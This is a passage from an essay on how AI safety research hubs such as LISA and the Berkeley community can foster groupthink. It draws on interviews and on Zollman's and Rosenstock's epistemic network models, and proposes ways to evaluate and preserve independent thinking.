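Job outcomes need more care because LISA's founders regard a member who leaves for a safety post at an AI company as a success, and Habryka might not. An evaluator should therefore report separately how many people went to companies, universities, governments and non-profits, and what they do there, so that readers who disagree about the companies can judge the results for themselves. The count also needs to include former residents who gave up on AI safety, since some of them may have avoided wasting several years by finding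 out in six weeks that they didn't like the work.

Rejected applicants have no reason to answer the hub's questions, so the hub would probably have to pay them. Paying 80 people £100 for each of two rounds of questions would cost £16,000, less than half of what CEEALAR has just spent on its roof.

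## Whether a hub makes its members think alike

An evaluation that measures only how much work a hub's members do could miss a mistake they have all come to share. Habryka had a similar worry in October 2022, in a list of doubts he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Many people in alignment had told him they found it hard to think clearly in their social surroundings. Many also said they had better ideas once they left Berkeley or kept some distance from the core of the community. Habryka didn't know whether evidence would support this, but he had noticed that a lot of people he once considered promising now felt an urge to stay away.

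According to a reply in the comments, the cause was Berkeley's strong status hierarchy, which had high stakes and unclear rules. People felt they had to hold certain views and show "good judgement" to get anything done, and the pressure grew after FTX collapsed and money became scarcer. The unclear rules probably matter a good deal. Someone who knows that a funder only cares about good experiments can disagree with the funder about everything else, but without that knowledge they have to be careful about every opinion.

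Habryka also said that several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments, or to threaten their writers. The subjects included OpenAI's attitude to alignment and the case for using gene drives against malaria. He said none of these people had posted a reply arguing against what they wanted removed.

Pace complained that people deferred too quickly. He thought discussion too often became a choice between Christiano's views and Yudkowsky's. He also said that anyone who showed some intelligence was soon treated as a great researcher for newcomers to learn from, although he thought fewer than a dozen people had done really great work.

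### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people which opinions they found hard to voice. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in alignment. *The Seeker's Game* retells comments from about ten of them as 23 short anonymous stories.

People kept quiet for different reasons. A young researcher avoided any question that might sound stupid, because he had come to find mentors and thought they would dismiss him. Another man had doubts about Google's investment in Anthropic but didn't tell his friends there, partly because he might apply for a job at the company. A third found it hard to ask whether EA did more harm than good because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it, and he feared losing them if he left.

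In one anecdote, a researcher happened to impress an established professional, who invited him to an after-hours office party he hadn't known about. Several well-known alignment researchers were there, and he thought their ideas might help his work. If useful conversations depend on invitations like this, newcomers have a good reason to be agreeable.

The visitor checked the stories with the people concerned some months later. They stood by 11 of them, felt more strongly about three, had softened on six and no longer agreed with three. They had softened on or withdrawn five of the six stories about keeping quiet at work. Perhaps people become bolder as they settle in, or perhaps the months after FTX were unusually tense. The visitor chose some of the stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the problem was.

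Not everybody felt constrained. A graduate on an AI safety programme felt he had finally come home after years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived. He presumably already agreed with the people he met there. A hub may therefore look conformist even if nobody changes their mind after arriving, because similar people choose to go there and its operator admits them.

A commenter who had stayed in the Bay Area for up to six weeks at a time reported that at nearly every social event there, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the commenter's own office. This hadn't happened in Boston, Oxford or Washington, even when the commenter was working full-time on related subjects. In Berkeley, people who annoy a colleague at work may therefore see that colleague socially the same day.

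Later accounts are mostly about the wider community. Irpan (2024), in *Switching to AI Safety*, found the community worthwhile "in moderation". He read LessWrong posts that people sent him but had no account. *What just happened?*, written in 2025 or later by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, attributes the community's failure to challenge AI companies to an extreme fear of criticising powerful people. The writer reread an old post on that subject and found that they had strongly downvoted it, probably because they feared the community would alienate OpenAI.

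That vote is better evidence than most memories because the writer cast it at the time. But anyone with a LessWrong account could have cast the same vote from anywhere, so moving away from Berkeley wouldn't necessarily have helped.

### Who corrects a researcher

Working alone frees researchers from trying to impress colleagues, but it also leaves nobody to notice their mistakes. Fox and colleagues wanted LISA to be a "melting pot" where researchers with different ideas would challenge each other. A member who studies the inside of neural networks might never question an assumption that everyone in that specialty shares, whereas someone who tests finished models might question it right away. Catalini's study of Paris laboratories gives some support for mixing people in this way, since the laboratories gained most from neighbours in other subjects.

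Putting critics in the same building doesn't guarantee that they will criticise each other's work, however. One person in *The Seeker's Game* avoided commenting on other people's alignment research because it led to long, tedious arguments, especially when the critic wasn't anonymous. Another complained that people attacked half-formed ideas before they could develop. They could both be right if people criticise a newcomer's rough idea freely but are more careful with an established colleague's research.

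LISA's founders said they would support a wide range of agendas to "decorrelate failure". Suppose a hub houses ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If they all depend on the same assumption, they may fail together, and that chance could be as low as 10%. Variety helps only if the projects don't share a hidden weakness, and people who talk every day may come to rely on the same mistaken assumption without noticing.

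Nothing LISA has published shows whether the policy works. It houses people with different jobs and backgrounds, but that doesn't show whether they still disagree after a year. The coworking study by Roche and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because start-ups copied their close neighbours' choice of software. They were probably taking good advice, but they became more alike as they took more of it.

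Hoagy Cunningham took up superposition because people in the London office were discussing it. That worked out well for him, but the same kind of conversation could have drawn a dozen people into an unproductive subject.

According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, groupthink is a danger when funders and researchers share a handful of buildings. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's parts do, may be an example. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream work and kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge of interest in it "misguided". He attributed the surge to the leaders of Anthropic and the funders around them. If he is right about the cause, jobs and grants would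 have drawn people to the subject wherever they worked.

LISA could test its policy with an inexpensive survey. It could ask members, on arrival and a year later, how likely they think various approaches are to work, and ask similar researchers who work elsewhere the same questions. If members' answers converged much more than the other researchers' answers, the office would probably be part of the reason. Members might have converged on the truth, so LISA would also have to check the forecasts against later results.

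### How sharing results can mislead a group

Colleagues can mislead each other even when they feel no pressure to agree. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagined four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that could be better or worse. Each uses the treatment that seems more likely to be better, but they learn nothing about the new one when they use the old one.

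Researchers A and B initially doubt the new treatment, so they use the old one. C and D prefer the new treatment and test it. It is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so anyone who sees it should multiply the odds in favour of the new treatment by two thirds. D's odds start at 66 to 34, or about 1.94, and fall to 0.86 after two discouraging results, which is a probability of 46%.

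The table gives each researcher's estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better:

| Researcher | At the start | After everyone sees both results | If C and D don't see each other's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

When everyone sees both results, all four estimates fall below 50%, so nobody tests the new treatment again and they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 16%, even if everyone is sensible and honest.

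If C and D don't see each other's results, D continues. D might still give up after another disappointment. If the odds stay the same in later rounds, the chance that D never gives up is only about one in three, which is still better than none. Recovery would also be slow, because B would return to the new treatment only after D had reported three more encouraging results than discouraging ones.

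Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups of different sizes. In some groups, everyone saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and saw only the results of the two people beside them. The rings settled on the better method more often but took longer. Among groups of six, about four times as many people changed methods after disappointing results in the fully connected group as in the most reliable one. Members of the sparser group disagreed for longer, which gave them time to gather better evidence.

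### When more sharing is better

Zollman's result depends on the two methods being almost equally good. In his simulations the old one succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5% of the time.

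The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring took 1,977, which would be 38 years if each round lasted a week.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when learning is hard, that is, when the group is small, each round produces little data, or the methods are nearly equally good. They found it odd to restrict information in exactly these cases. A group could instead include some stubborn people who keep testing an unpopular method, or it could require more evidence before giving one up. Everyone would still see all the results.

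This reply is less reassuring for AI safety than for a large medical field. Often only a few people work on a research agenda, and two agendas can be very hard to compare, so AI safety might fall within the narrow range where Zollman's warning applies. Rosenstock and colleagues didn't claim to know which real communities resemble which model, and they became less confident in the effect without dismissing it.

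### What the models leave out

These models assume that everyone reports results honestly, whereas the people interviewed in Berkeley were hiding their doubts. Connecting people in a ring helps protect the group from being misled by chance results, but it does little for members who are afraid to share their doubts. If members keep discouraging results to themselves because a funder sits nearby, the office has too little communication, and separating people further would make that worse.

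The models also leave out some of the main benefits of an office. The researchers in them never find an error in a colleague's experiment or think of a third method. AI safety may well need an approach that nobody has proposed yet, and a conversation between two people with different training is one way to find it.

Members of different hubs read the same papers and LessWrong posts, so moving half of a hub's members to another city would cut far fewer connections than it seems. Researchers also need money to keep working on an unpopular idea. In Zollman's example, D can continue for as long as D believes in the new treatment, but an independent researcher can continue only until the grant runs out.

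### Smaller hubs, short visits and distance

Several small hubs with different emphases would come closest to what Zollman recommends. One could persist with an approach that the others had abandoned, and tell them if it began to work. The hubs would have to stay in touch, or a mistaken one might never learn from the rest. But Zollman also found that groups of six did worse when a person's contacts all talked to each other, as they would in a small office, so splitting one large hub into several close-knit ones might help less than it appears.

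Different hubs may also become alike if they depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving has supported Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA, so each has an interest in doing work that Coefficient Giving approves of. The funder could instead use its influence to encourage variety, by promising several years of money to a few people with unpopular approaches. That would supply the stubborn researchers Rosenstock and colleagues wanted, without limiting how much researchers talk to each other.

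Short visits let people hear criticism and then decide at home what to make of it. They may also provide much of a hub's good company. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven* describes an enthusiastic visitor who moved to Berkeley and found that about half of the people he had liked at events lived elsewhere. *InkSF* describes a plan to live first in San Francisco and then in Berkeley, so that "a single groupthink" wouldn't win. Visits work best for people with secure jobs elsewhere, because a newcomer with four weeks to find a mentor has even more reason than a permanent member to avoid asking questions that might sound stupid.

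A distant residence such as CEEALAR keeps people away from the parties and the funders' offices for longer. The community's opinion still matters to residents, because those who want an extension have to report their karma. Twenty people who eat together every night can also develop their own orthodoxy.

Some critics would rather move the centre itself. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, signed "Mr. Counsel", argues that the community has cut itself off from conservatives and classical liberals who might share its fear of an unaccountable AI with power over courts and markets. When members discussed where else to live, they paid more attention to ticks and mosquitoes than to which people they would never meet. The writer, who admits to having an outsider's view, prefers somewhere like Boston. Political isolation matters more for people who work on policy than for those who need help with a proof.

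Dispersal has a serious downside, though. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimated that 400 or more rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, and reported that Habryka suspected the wider rationalist community basically wouldn't exist without Berkeley. If he is right, people who think better away from Berkeley still depend on others staying there.

An office could also protect independent thought without moving anybody. The astronomers who made the first picture of a black hole divided into four teams, and no team saw another's image until all had finished. Members of a hub could similarly write down their opinions of a project before they discuss it. An operator could also collect anonymous criticism and pass it on, which would help the person who found open disagreement too tiring. This would cost very little, and the operator could count how many members changed or dropped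 a project as a result.
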